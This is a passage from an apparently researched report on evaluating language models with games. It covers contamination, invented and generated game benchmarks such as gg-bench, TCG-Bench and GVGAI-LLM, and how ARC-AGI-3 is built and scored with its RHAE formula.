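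The method also misses contamination that both generations share. If the older and newer models had both trained on the public solutions, both would benefit and the gap would not change. Turkel and colleagues state this limitation. Only the solutions to the 46 tasks are secret. The tasks and the checks that decide whether a model has passed are public for both groups, and a developer could work out solutions from them. An unchanged gap therefore does not show that the tasks are new to the models.

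### Training on lookalike tasks

None of these methods is good at detecting training on tasks that only resemble the test. ARC Prize found evidence of such training because the researchers could read Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning, where the model used the ARC colour code unprompted. This evidence would not appear if the training examples used a different colour code.

According to ARC Prize, the risk is that a private test set keeps the particular tasks secret but not the kind of task. A developer who trains a model on millions of generated puzzles never sees a private one, but many private puzzles will resemble something in the training data.

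A hypothetical example shows why this works best on narrow tests. Suppose each puzzle applies two operations in sequence, such as rotating a shape and then recolouring it, chosen from a set of 50. There are 2,500 possible sequences, so a model trained on a million generated puzzles would see each one about 400 times. A private puzzle would then almost certainly use a sequence the model had trained on, even if nobody had leaked the puzzle. With three operations there are 125,000 sequences, and each would appear about eight times. With four there are 6.25 million, and most would not appear at all.

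Training of this kind could easily pass the checks described above. The model cannot answer questions about private tasks, because it has never seen them. Its scores on public and withheld tasks rise together, since the generated tasks resemble both groups. Testers can detect the training with an obscure variant only if it differs from the tasks the developer generated, and they rarely know what those were. A variant that does differ can produce uneven results like those of Claude Opus 5 on the Witness puzzles.

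This training still teaches the model something, just as a person improves at one type of puzzle by practising hundreds of them. But a high score is then evidence that the model can solve tasks of this type, not that it can quickly learn a type it has not seen before. Keeping a test set private, as ARC Prize does for ARC-AGI-3, protects against leaks but does not by itself solve this problem.

### Knowing the right move and playing it

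Contamination does not guarantee a high score. In 2024, *BALROG* reported that models could state the right action when asked about a situation in a game and then fail to take it during play. Those models are now old, but Gemini 3.6 Flash showed a similar weakness in the 2026 run in Pokémon Red. It knew how the story begins, yet it got stuck after reaching the right building with the right parcel.

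In one case of this gap from the *FlashAdventure* quiz, GPT-4o gave a partly correct answer about a tent in a room-escape game and reached the right conclusion, but did not act on it when it played. The researchers also compared the ten answers with what the models did in the corresponding situations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered every question wrongly but acted correctly in four of the seven situations it reached. Something on the screen was evidently enough to guide it, so a wrong quiz answer does not mean a model will play badly.

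Another experiment in *FlashAdventure* came close to deliberately contaminating a model by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet hints drawn from walkthroughs when it stopped making progress. In the Sherlock Holmes game, the model reached one milestone in 1,000 turns without hints and every milestone in 758 turns with them, so it had lacked little besides knowledge of what to do. In an office-escape game that depends on matching visual patterns, it could not carry out the instructions and did not reach the first milestone even with a hint every 50 turns.

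The value of prior knowledge therefore depends on what else the game demands. The short Game Boy tasks also suggest this. Despite Pokémon Red's fame, Gemma 4 31B completed 38.8% of the tasks in that game, slightly below its average of 40.7% across all ten games. These tasks depend heavily on reading the screen and lining up with objects, and a walkthrough helps little with either. So a low score on a famous game is poor evidence that a model has not read about it. If the model's perception or control later improves, its score may jump because it can use what it already knew, and a tester could mistake the jump for a better ability to learn new games.

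## Experiments with invented and generated games

Several research groups have invented games for testing, or had language models write them, because a model cannot have read a walkthrough of an unpublished game. Most of these groups tell the player the rules before play, which affects how to interpret a loss.

### What a loss means when the rules are known

A player who does not know a game's rules has to use moves to discover them. If the tester writes the rules out, the player can work out the result of a move without making it, so poor exploration cannot explain a loss. The most likely explanation is poor planning, but testers also have to check whether the player misread the board, misapplied a rule or gave its answer in the wrong format.

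*GameTraversalBenchmark* (Nasir, James and Togelius, 2024) tested a very simple form of planning on 150 maps that language models had drawn in text characters. The model being tested receives the whole map, a list of the tiles it can walk on, its own position and the position of the next target, and it writes out all its moves at once. It earns 200 points for stopping on the target and loses 100 for ending eight or more tiles away. It also loses one point for each move and each badly formed answer. Nasir and colleagues compared the result with the shortest route, calculated by a standard route-finding algorithm.

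GPT-4-Turbo scored 45% of the maximum and OpenAI's o1 scored 68%. Every model outside the top four did worse than a program that measured the distance to the target and then made that many moves at random. These models date from 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do. Because the test gives models the rules and the full map, missing information can't explain a low score, though a model could still fail by losing track of which characters sit above one another.

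### A rule change that defeats a memorised strategy

A player that knows a game's rules may still rely on a strategy it has memorised for a similar game. A small change to a game called Isolation shows how testers could catch this. Isolation comes from gg-bench, a collection of games that a language model wrote for *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Two players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13. Neither may claim a square next to one that either player has claimed, and whoever makes the last legal move wins.

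The first player can always win. They start with the middle square, number 7, which closes squares 6 and 8 and leaves two identical halves, 1 to 5 and 9 to 13. After that, they mirror every move the opponent makes, answering 4 with 10 and 1 with 13. The mirrored move is always legal, because the halves matched before the opponent moved and a move in one half cannot close a square in the other. The first player therefore always makes the last move.

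If the rule is changed so that the player who makes the last move loses, the mirror strategy still guarantees the last move, because the board and the legal moves are the same. It therefore loses every game, even against an opponent who moves at random. On a line of three squares, for example, taking the middle square wins at once under the original rule but loses at once under the new one. The first player can win instead by taking an end square, because the opponent then has to take the other end.

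A model that recalled the strategy without working out why it wins would go from winning every game as first player to losing every one, while a model that planned from the rules would see that the strategy now leads to defeat. The reversed game may also be harder, so testers would need to compare a search program's results on both versions before attributing a drop in the model's results to memory. Verma and colleagues note that the rules of their games are easy to edit, but their own experiments used the games as generated.

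### Games written by a language model

To build gg-bench, Verma and colleagues asked o1 for 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games that a person could play in a text window. The model then wrote a program for each game, including a function that lists the legal moves, and a note explaining what each numbered move means. This cost $1,162. The researchers discarded programs that crashed, games with too many possible moves, and games that lasted more than 100 moves or 90 minutes in a trial run.

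The researchers then trained a separate agent as the opponent for each game, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Training lasted a million steps, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The agent faced a random player for the first quarter of training and earlier copies of itself after that, which is called self-play. At first all of its own moves were random, but by the end only about one in ten were. In a match, the agent also simulates 100 games from the current position and picks the move with the most simulated wins.

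The researchers saved each agent at four points in its training and played these versions against one another. They kept a game only if one version beat another more than 80% of the time. The losing version in the most one-sided pairing became the opponent for language models. Only 126 of the 1,000 games passed every check.

Each language model played 30 matches of each game. It received the rules, the current position, and a list of legal moves with their meanings. Four models that answer directly won between 7.4% and 9.5% of their matches, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won the most. Among reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, OpenAI's o3-mini won 31.1%, DeepSeek-R1 won 32.5% and o1 won 36.3%.

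Most of GPT-4o's failures were losses to the agent, and only a small share came from invalid moves. In a match of Cross Over, a game about invading the other side's territory, o1 moved a piece to a square where the agent could capture it. o1 captured a piece in return but left its own territory undefended, with one piece unused for the whole match. It had the rules and the list of moves, so the mistake was a failure to foresee the agent's replies. Although o1 had written the rulebooks, it still lost most matches. It ranked first among the seven models, which may partly be because the games reflect its own idea of what a game is like, but the experiment cannot separate this from better planning.

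The stronger versions of the trained agents won 91% of their matches on average against the chosen opponents, which shows that the games can be won and that a language model's 9% is far from the best possible score. This evidence may be weaker for some games, because Verma and colleagues compared the versions "across six matches". If that means six matches for each pair, many games could have passed the check by luck. In a game decided by coin tosses, one side would win at least five of six matches in about 22% of pairings. Four versions make six pairings, so about three-quarters of such games would pass.

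The agents' results cannot show whether people would find a game fair, interesting or possible to learn. Beating the opponent is not proof of expert play either, because the opponent is the weaker version in its pairing. Agents interact only with a game's program, so they also cannot detect when it departs from the rulebook. The researchers played ten of the games themselves and found that all ten programs matched their rulebooks. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because if a fifth of the collection were faulty, ten random games would still all look correct about one time in ten.

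It is also uncertain how new the games are. Verma and colleagues compared the games' code with a plagiarism detector and found moderate similarity, much of it from standard code that every game needs. They compared the games only with one another, not with games already in the training data. When they ran the same process with GPT-4o, ten of its 1,000 games survived filtering, and eight of those were nearly identical to tic-tac-toe. The checks also favoured games that are easy to program. Games about numbers rose from 20% of the collection before filtering to 37% afterwards, while combat games fell from 31% to 9%.

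Verma and colleagues expect stronger models to write harder games, which would let researchers replace the collection as scores rise. Nobody appears to have published a re-run with models from 2026. The win rates above therefore apply only to older models, and it is unknown whether these 126 games would be difficult for current ones.

### An invented card game with adjustable difficulty

The strength of the opponents in gg-bench varies from game to game and is not controlled. *Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) instead presents a single game, TCG-Bench, with an opponent whose strength can be set. It is a trading-card game in the style of Magic: The Gathering. Each player starts with 10 life points and tries to reduce the other's to zero using champions, which stay on the table and attack; spells, which work once; and tricks, which respond to the other player's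 moves. The model is given the rules and the text of the cards, so it does not have to discover any rules, but it has to plan without seeing its opponent's hand.

The program that runs the game is public, but the 30 cards used for testing are private. If the cards leak, the researchers can write new ones and keep the program. A commercial model's provider still receives the card texts during testing, as with ARC Prize's semi-private set.

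For each legal move, the opponent plays *k* simulated games to the end with random moves, then chooses the move that won most often. Raising *k* makes it stronger. The tested models' average win rate was 35.8% at *k* = 1, 13.1% at *k* = 5 and 2.5% at *k* = 1,000. Grok-3 Mini had the best result at *k* = 1, winning 53.4%, but fell to 18.2% at *k* = 2. Longer reasoning did not consistently help, unlike in gg-bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash won 52.4% with its reasoning mode on and 46.0% with it off at *k* = 1, but 11.0% with it on and 17.2% with it off at *k* = 5.

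Some of the losses were due to formatting. By default, the program accepted a move only if it appeared between two specified tags, and otherwise played a random legal move for the model. Alrashed and colleagues also tried a lenient method that searched the whole answer for a legal move, which raised the largest Qwen3 model's win rate from about 20% to about 33% at *k* = 2. The rejected moves were evidently better than random ones, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that current models play worse than a random player. Models also did worse when the same game was in Arabic, partly because of badly formatted answers. The paper's text and tables give different figures for several win rates, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

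A win rate also depends heavily on the type of opponent. Against an opponent that used a more elaborate search with a similar budget, three Qwen3 models won between about 56% and 73% of their games. The researchers suspect that the elaborate search wastes its small budget on early moves and finishes too few simulated games to identify winning moves. They have not measured how well people play, so the setting of *k* that matches a competent human is unknown.

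Alrashed and colleagues also deliberately contaminated a small open model, SmolLM3-3B, by training it on 2,000 records of games played by a strong simulated player, mixed with 8,000 ordinary examples. Its win rate at *k* = 5 rose from 16% to 30%. The researchers take this as a reason to keep the cards private, but the program and a second set of cards are public, so a developer could still produce any number of similar records and train on them. Some of the gain may come from learning to format answers correctly. Comparing the model with one trained only on the format would have helped test this.

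The published results cover only models from 2025 or earlier, though the researchers invite others to submit newer ones to their leaderboard.

### Counting wasted moves

Win rates show little about how a model failed, especially when it almost never wins. In *GVGAI-LLM*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) adapted 118 games from the General Video Game AI competition and added measures of how a model plays. The games are written in a description language, a compact notation for objects, what happens when they touch, and how the game ends. A translator turns each rule into a sentence, for example that when the player touches a key, the key disappears and the player obtains it. At every step the model receives the translated rules, the level as a grid of text characters, a list of what each character stands for, and its own position, but no record of earlier steps.

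The meaningful step ratio is the share of a model's actions that change the score or the visible grid. Walking into a wall, doing nothing, and moves that cancel out within four steps do not count. If a model takes ten steps, three of them into a wall and two going left and straight back, the other five count and the ratio is 50%. Step efficiency compares the average number of steps in a win with the longest attempt on that level.

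GPT-4o-mini won 10% of its attempts on 540 levels, and about half of its steps were meaningful, meaning that they changed the grid. This ratio can mislead because wandering counts as meaningful, while waiting for an enemy to pass counts as wasted even when it is a good move. In Bomberman the model reached 86% without winning once. Li and colleagues found that repeated collisions were a clearer sign of trouble. Models walked into walls for an average of 137 steps in a row in attempts they lost, compared with 14 in attempts they won. In some of these cases, a model kept walking towards a key on the other side of a wall.

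Models also misread the game, mixing up rows and columns or treating distant objects as neighbours. In several games the character that stands for the player changes when the player picks up a key. One Gemini model concluded that the player had vanished, although the prompt gave the rule and the new character's meaning. These failures occurred with known rules and had little to do with planning.

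A 2026 revision of the paper added two newer models, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek 3.2, which allows a comparison over time on this test. The table gives win rates on six of the games, each of which every language model attempted 25 times. RealSokoban has the same rules as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban but uses harder levels designed by people. OLETS is a search program that won the original competition by trying out sequences of moves in a copy of the game before acting.

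| Player | Aliens | Boulderdash | Escape | Sokoban | RealSokoban | Zelda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 80% | 0% | 44% | 52% | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 0% | 96% | 68% | 4% | 76% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 60% | 56% | 24% | 64% |
| OLETS | 100% | 56% | 68% | 24% | 0% | 76% |

Li and colleagues conclude that language models cannot plan a path the way a search algorithm does. The newer results weaken that claim, because Gemini 3 Flash beat the search program in Escape and Sokoban. Boulderdash is better evidence of a limit, because none of the nine models ever won it. It combines large levels, fast enemies and boulders that can trap the player. The revision did not test the strongest models of 2026.

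The phrase "infinite games" in the paper's title fits the description language, in which people or programs can write any number of new games. The experiments, however, used the competition's existing games, many of which imitate published arcade games. They are therefore weak evidence of how a model copes with a new game, but good evidence of how well it applies written rules.

### Adapting popular games

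The games described so far are mostly played on simple boards and grids. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) wanted a sample closer to the games people choose to play. They took 7,500 entries from the most popular games in Apple's App Store in 15 countries, plus 500 independent games from the computer game shop Steam. They kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then rated how well each would work as a short test, and the researchers selected 100.

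Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each game for a web browser. A test program looked for bugs, and then one of the researchers played the game and described problems for the model to fix. This took about five rounds on average, and making a game took about half an hour. People could also create variants by suggesting new mechanics. The researchers published 10 games and kept 90 private.

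The human baseline came from 106 people recruited online. Each person played ten games for two minutes apiece, so about ten or eleven people played each game. The seven models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also had two minutes of game time. The harness paused the game every second, showed the model recent screenshots and its own notes, and asked for the next second's key presses. People and models were told what the game was about and how to control it, but they had to discover some mechanics themselves, so a poor score can reflect poor exploration as well as poor planning.

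A model's score on a game is its points as a percentage of the median human's, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 10,000. Ying and colleagues take the geometric mean of the 100 scores by multiplying them together and taking the hundredth root. The highest-scoring model, GPT-5.2, reached 8.5, and the differences among the top six models were not statistically significant.

In summary, the researchers report that the best models scored under 10% of the human average on most games. Their detailed results show that models scored under 1% of the human median on 30% to 40% of the games. On most of the others they reached 10% to 30%, and on a few easy ones they beat people. Using the geometric mean lowers the overall figure considerably. Suppose a model scores 25 on 65 games and the minimum of 1 on the other 35. Its ordinary average is 16.6, but its geometric mean is about 8.1. If the minimum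 were 0.1, the geometric mean would be about 3.6. The choice of minimum therefore affects the overall figure, but the models were far behind people on any of these measures.

Models did about equally badly on games that need no quick responses, so slow reactions do not explain the gap. They also took 12 to 18 times as long as people to finish. They did worst on games that the researchers had rated as demanding in memory, planning or learning how the game's world works. But a single game often needs several of these abilities, and scores fell as that number rose, so the ratings cannot show which ability was missing.

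The code, pictures and levels of an adapted popular game are new, so a model cannot recall solutions to the levels. But the researchers wanted each version to keep the original's main mechanics, and the originals are popular enough for players to have discussed them widely. Ying helped write a 2025 definition of a novel game that requires unfamiliar rules or objectives. A faithful copy does not meet that definition, but a variant with an added mechanic might. The human players may well have known similar games too, so the human baseline may not measure first contact with the mechanics either.

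As with ARC-AGI-3, models' prior knowledge will matter more if scores rise, and keeping the games private does not prevent training on similar ones. Nobody seems to have published a later re-run, so the gap between these models and people may be different for newer models.

### Judging a game without playing it

Planning from known rules can also be tested without asking for any moves. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the rules of 121 two-player board games and asked them to judge each game. The games are variants of tic-tac-toe with different board sizes, winning lines or starting advantages. In one, four in a row wins on a 10 by 10 board and the second player places two pieces on the first turn. More than 450 people took part, about 20 for each game and question.

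One question was about fairness, or who was likely to win. Answering it well requires imagining how both sides would play, so it tests much the same ability as choosing a move, applied to the whole game. For 78 of the games, the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play and compare the answers with it using R². Here, R² measures how closely two sets of judgements rise and fall together, with 1 as a perfect match.

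People's judgements had an R² of 0.62 with perfect play. GPT-4 scored 0.31 when it answered directly, which was worse than the 0.39 of a program that estimated the winner by making both sides play at random. Writing out its reasoning first raised GPT-4's score only to 0.38. The reasoning models scored higher, with o1 at 0.50, o3 at 0.71 and GPT-5 at 0.82. Agreement with people improved up to o3 and then fell with GPT-5, whose answers were closer to perfect play than to what beginners expect. A tester would therefore rank o3 above GPT-5 for anticipating human players, but below it for giving correct answers.

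The second question was how much fun the game would be, and participants could define fun as they liked. Reasoning models again tended to match people's answers better than models that answered directly, but newer ones did not consistently do better than older ones. The human answers were also predictions, since nobody had played the games, and they sometimes fell into two groups.

Collins and colleagues looked for signs that models were simulating play. DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning can be read, simulated play for some games but more often used other methods, such as analogies with games it knew. Models did not reason longer about games that were less like tic-tac-toe. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025, so the study does not show whether later models work out unfamiliar rules more thoroughly before judging a game.

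## How ARC-AGI-3 is built and scored

Most of the invented games described so far came with written rules. In ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize withholds the rules and the goal, then counts how many actions a player needs to work them out and win. It uses a formula to convert that count into a percentage. The formula's details matter a lot, and ARC Prize changed some of them three weeks after launching the test on 25 March 2026.

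### What the player sees and does

A game opens with a frame, a single picture of the 64 by 64 grid. The player takes one action and receives the next frame, or several frames in a row if something moves across the screen. The game doesn't change between actions, however long the player thinks. The designers chose this turn-based format to test reasoning rather than perception or reflexes.

ARC Prize's documentation lists seven actions besides a reset. Four of them nominally mean up, down, left and right, but their effects vary from game to game. The fifth might pick up, rotate or attach something. The sixth is a click on one cell. The seventh is undo, which ARC Prize added after players of an early version asked for it, according to *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). Each game uses only some of these actions. Players can see which ones are available, but in games with clicking they have to find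 out which of the 4,096 cells respond.

A reset restarts the current level, and two resets in a row restart the whole game. Undo changes the state of the game, so it counts as an action under ARC Prize's definition. When a player undoes a mistake, both the mistake and the undo count as actions.

The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and *T(s, a, s′)* is always 0 or 1. A player may still be unsure what will happen, but only because they don't know a rule or the screen doesn't show everything. ARC Prize acknowledged in September 2026 that determinism makes the games much simpler than the real world.

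Each game consists of levels that the player must finish in order. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned with new mechanics. In the public game ls20, for example, the player moves around a map and has to put a symbol through several transformations before bringing it to an object that it matches. The designers wanted difficulty to come from such combinations, so they avoided games that repeat one mechanic on a larger scale. In the invented game with four unlabelled keys, a second level might add a gate that only a blue square can pass, so the player has to change colour between the gate and the orange outline.

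The designers required at least six levels per game. The 25 public games have six to ten levels each, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

### How ARC Prize made the games

ARC Prize set up its own game studio. A developer wrote a description of each game, which the team reviewed before anyone programmed the game. The developer then built a prototype and tested it on colleagues before members of the public played it. If fewer than two of ten people finished a game, the developer had to revise it. Developers usually had three or four games in progress at once and often found thinking of a new game harder than programming it.

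The studio started with Unity, a commercial game engine, but found it too slow and wrote its own in Python. It aimed for 1,000 frames per second, fast enough for a program to take a million steps in about 17 minutes.

ARC-AGI-3 games cannot contain words, numbers, recognisable pictures or cultural conventions such as green for "go". The designers publish only a four-character code for each game, because its full name might hint at the goal. People should be able to finish a game in about 20 minutes. The designers also compared the lengths of programs that solve different games, to avoid games that are near-copies of each other.

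The preview in summer 2025 showed that the games also had to be hard to beat by luck. ARC Prize published three games and ran a competition on three hidden ones. The winning program, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the frame. It finished 18 levels but took 255,964 actions, about 14,000 per level. In the game vc33, it clicked nearly 350 times without result before it learned which cells responded. ARC Prize concluded that some preview games were too easy to beat by trying actions without reasoning.

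Before release, programs played every game in the full test with random moves. One test ran for up to 50,000 steps to check that nobody could win a level by accident. In a longer test of a million steps, every level after the tutorial had to remain unbeaten. A third test ran another million steps across all levels to find crashes and faulty frames. The designers also replayed recorded wins and losses to check that the same actions always gave the same result.

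The designers then mapped each level to estimate the chance of winning it by random play. A program starts from the opening state, tries every valid action, and records each new state it reaches. If two routes lead to the same frame and the same hidden information, the program counts the end point as one state. The designers can calculate this chance from the resulting network of states connected by actions.

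Many levels have too many states to map completely, but a partial map still limits the range of possible values for the chance that random play wins. Suppose random play wins inside the mapped part once in 50,000 attempts and leaves the mapped part once in 20,000. The overall chance of winning is then at least 1 in 50,000 and at most the sum of the two chances, about 1 in 14,300.

A level passes if random play wins it no more than once in 10,000 attempts. For example, suppose a level has four keys, only one of which is right at each step, and a wrong press ends the attempt. Random play would win a six-step version once in 4,096 attempts, which is too often, but a seven-step version would pass because random play would win it only once in 16,384 attempts.

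The designers' example of the method does not meet this limit. In *ARC-AGI-3*, they calculate that random play has a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level of ls20, about 28 times what the limit allows. They state the limit for levels in general, but elsewhere they accept that a random player may occasionally win a tutorial level, so it presumably applies only to later levels. This exception has little effect on scores, since the first of ls20's seven levels contributes less than 4% of the game's score.

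More importantly, the limit of one win in 10,000 attempts covers only uninformed play. StochasticGoose chose actions that were likely to have an effect, and Blind Squirrel, the runner-up in the preview, built a map of states and dropped actions that led nowhere. Programs like these could win some levels far more often than that. The test's main defence against them is that it counts actions.

### Public and private games

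ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3 as hundreds of games with thousands of levels. The three sets that make up the test contain 135 games, which at the average length of the public ones would be about 1,000 levels:

- 25 public games, which show people and developers what the format is like.
- 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.
- 55 fully private games, which it uses for its prize competition and shares with very few partners.

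ARC Prize deliberately made the private games out-of-distribution relative to the public ones because it considers the public and private tasks in its earlier tests too similar. The private games are harder, use a wider range of mechanics and share few mechanics with the public set. ARC Prize also made the public set much smaller. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one.

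ARC Prize never includes public-set scores on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying the moves of human players. ARC Prize also could not rule out that a developer had trained a model on the public games or designed a harness with them in mind. The public games are also easier than the private ones, so even an honest score on them would be higher than the same system's score on the private set. A separate community leaderboard accepts self-reported scores from anyone, which ARC Prize does not normally verify.

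Developers can still train on lookalike games, because ARC Prize's engine is open source and anyone can use it to write new games in the same format. ARC Prize says it will discount gains from such training "to the extent possible". Its main protection is how much the private games differ from anything a developer would think to generate, but outsiders cannot check this because they can examine only the public games.

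### The formula

ARC Prize scores systems by Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"), which compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished the level. If an even number of people finished, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts, so with four finishers the baseline is the third-lowest count.

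Let *h* be the human baseline for a level and *a* the number of actions the system took. *ARC-AGI-3* then gives these formulas:

- Level score: *S* = [min(1.15, *h* / *a*)]². A level that the system does not finish scores 0.
- Game score: *E* = min(*C*, *W*). For a game with *n* levels, *W* = (1 × *S₁* + 2 × *S₂* + … + *n* × *Sₙ*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*). If the system finishes the first *k* levels, *C* = (1 + 2 + … + *k*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*).
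- Total score: *T* = the sum of all the game scores divided by the number of games.

*W* is an average that weights each level by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. *C* is a cap that depends only on how many levels the system finished.

For example, a game might have five levels with human baselines of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. A model might finish the first three levels in 10, 40 and 30 actions and then fail the fourth.

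| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | not finished | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | not reached | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4.5 and the weights add up to 15, so the game score is 4.5 / 15 = 30%. The cap is (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%, so it doesn't affect this score. Counting only finished levels would give three out of five, or 60%. The weights lower that to 40%, and the model's slow second level lowers it by another 10 percentage points. Without squaring, the second level would have lowered it by about 7.

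ARC Prize scores each level separately, which keeps long levels from outweighing short ones. In the game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five. If ARC Prize added up the actions for the whole game, a player who wasted five actions on level 6 would lose as much as one who needed twice the usual number on level 1.

A system can make up for a slow level by being faster than people on another, but the cap keeps it from making up for an unfinished level this way. If the model in the example had easily beaten the baseline on the first three levels, its average could have risen above 40%, but the cap would have held its score at 40%.

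### How much credit a fast level earns

The designers limit the credit a system gets for beating the baseline because it may find a shortcut. If people need 20 actions to finish a level and a system finds a shortcut that takes two, the ratio is 10, and without a limit, that level could dominate the score for the whole game.

The text and the formula in *ARC-AGI-3* give different limits for a level score. The text sets the maximum at 115%, but the formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a score of about 132%. The software evidently uses the 115% limit, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives 1.15 as the maximum for a level, and ARC Prize recorded the change in its software as a rise in the "per-level score cap" to 115%.

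The difference affects systems that beat people on most levels but do badly on one. Suppose a system earns the highest possible score on the first four levels of the five-level game. On the last level, which has a baseline of 50 actions, it can take up to 59 actions under the prose description and still score 100% for the game, compared with 83 under the formula. The difference hardly mattered for the models available at launch, which rarely finished any level.

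### The cut-off at five times the human count

ARC Prize stops a model if it hasn't finished a level after taking five times as many actions as the human baseline. On a level with a baseline of 20 actions, the model gets 100. Testing a leading model on the full set costs tens of thousands of dollars, and without a limit a stuck model could keep playing for a very long time.

The designers consider the cutoff's effect on scores negligible. A level that takes five times the baseline earns only (1/5)² = 4%, so a model stopped there loses very little on that level. But it also can't play the later levels, which carry more weight.

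Suppose a model needs 60 actions to understand the first level of the five-level game, then matches the human baseline on the others. Without a limit, it would score about 94%. With the limit, ARC Prize stops it after 50 actions and it scores 0%. This case is extreme, since later levels add new mechanics and a model that struggled with the first would probably struggle again. Still, the limit can lower scores by more than a negligible amount, and ARC Prize could measure this effect by letting a few models play without it.

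The cut-off also makes brute force much less useful. StochasticGoose's average of 14,000 actions per level would far exceed the limit on any level with a baseline of a few dozen actions.

### Arguments over squaring and weighting

In the 2025 preview, ARC Prize used the plain ratio *h* / *a*. It now squares the ratio because the designers consider half credit too generous for a system that needed twice as many actions as a person.

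| Actions the system needs | Plain ratio | Squared ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the baseline | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 times as many | 67% | 44% |
| 2 times as many | 50% | 25% |
| 3 times as many | 33% | 11% |
| 5 times as many | 20% | 4% |

The designers also present squaring as a penalty for very inefficient play. The cut-off now stops such play, so this reason is weaker, and squaring mainly affects systems that take one to five times as many actions as people.

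The online critic momom2 objects in *momom2's shortform* that squaring punishes below-human play "for no reason" and that the weights favour the hardest levels. In momom2's view, the score is informative only near human performance and comes close to a yes-or-no answer about whether a system matches people.

The launch results partly support this criticism. A score of 0.5% across 55 games equals 27.5% of one game's score. In a seven-level game, finishing only the first level at human efficiency earns 1/28 of the game's score, or about 3.6%, so eight such successes would be enough to reach 0.5% overall. A system that did this in every game and nothing else would score 3.6%, which leaves very little room on the scale to tell weak systems apart.

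ARC Prize wants to show how close models are to human ability, so it is reasonable for the score to be most precise near that level. Publishing the number of finished levels next to the score would meet most of the objection. ARC Prize did this in the 2025 preview, and the two measures ranked two systems in opposite order. Blind Squirrel finished 13 levels with 109,108 actions and scored 6.71%, while Fluxonian finished only five levels with 11,890 actions but scored 8.04%. ARC Prize gave second place to Blind Squirrel.

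Squaring may matter less for recent models. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they finished a game. By September 2026 it had found that frontier models' action counts are generally within the human range once they understand the mechanics. Squaring the ratio changes it little when a model is close to the baseline, so these models' scores depend mostly on whether they finish the levels.

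Weighting later levels more heavily makes sense because early levels are easy and random play sometimes wins them. However, it gives the most weight to the levels with the least human data. In the public game sp80, only two of 12 people finished all six levels, so the last level's baseline comes from two people, yet that level counts for 6/21, or 29%, of the game's score. Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to model actions also magnifies any error in the baseline. If a model takes 40 actions, it scores 25% with a baseline of 20 and 36% with a baseline of 24. Without squaring, the score would change only from 50% to 60%. momom2 also considers the baselines very noisy.

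### Why the launch scores changed

ARC Prize added the squaring and the weights to its software on 9 March 2026, shortly before launch. At launch, the baseline was the second-best person's performance on each level, and no level could score more than 100%. On 14 April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median person's performance and raised the limit to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). By then, players and developers had submitted nearly a million sets of results on the public games, and ARC Prize had noticed two problems.

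One was luck, because in at least one level a player had to make an early choice without knowing which option led to the shortest solution. Suppose the left path takes eight actions and the right path takes 16, and five of ten people choose each. Under the launch rule, the baseline is eight, so a model that goes right and plays perfectly from then on scores 25%. Under the new rule, the baseline is the sixth-best result, which is 16, and the same model scores 100%.

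The other problem was that one slow level kept a player below 100% for the whole game, even if the player had easily beaten the baseline on every other level. The higher limit lets fast levels compensate for slow ones. It also made the cap *C* necessary to prevent very fast play on a few levels from making up for levels that a system never finished.

The scores of the four models ARC Prize listed at launch also changed. The March figures below come from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the April figures come from the revised edition of *ARC-AGI-3*.

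| Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The new formula does not fully explain these changes. The median player never uses fewer actions than the second-best, and a higher limit cannot lower a score, so the same run should score at least as much as before. But GPT-5.4's score fell. ARC Prize may have rerun the models or changed some private games, as it did with 15 of the 25 public games on the same day. The April figures also seem to have only one meaningful decimal place, so ARC Prize may have truncated 0.26% to 0.2%.

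ARC Prize estimated that the new rules raised scores by about half a percentage point overall, for both people and AI. None of the four models gained that much, so the estimate probably refers to other results, such as those on the public games.

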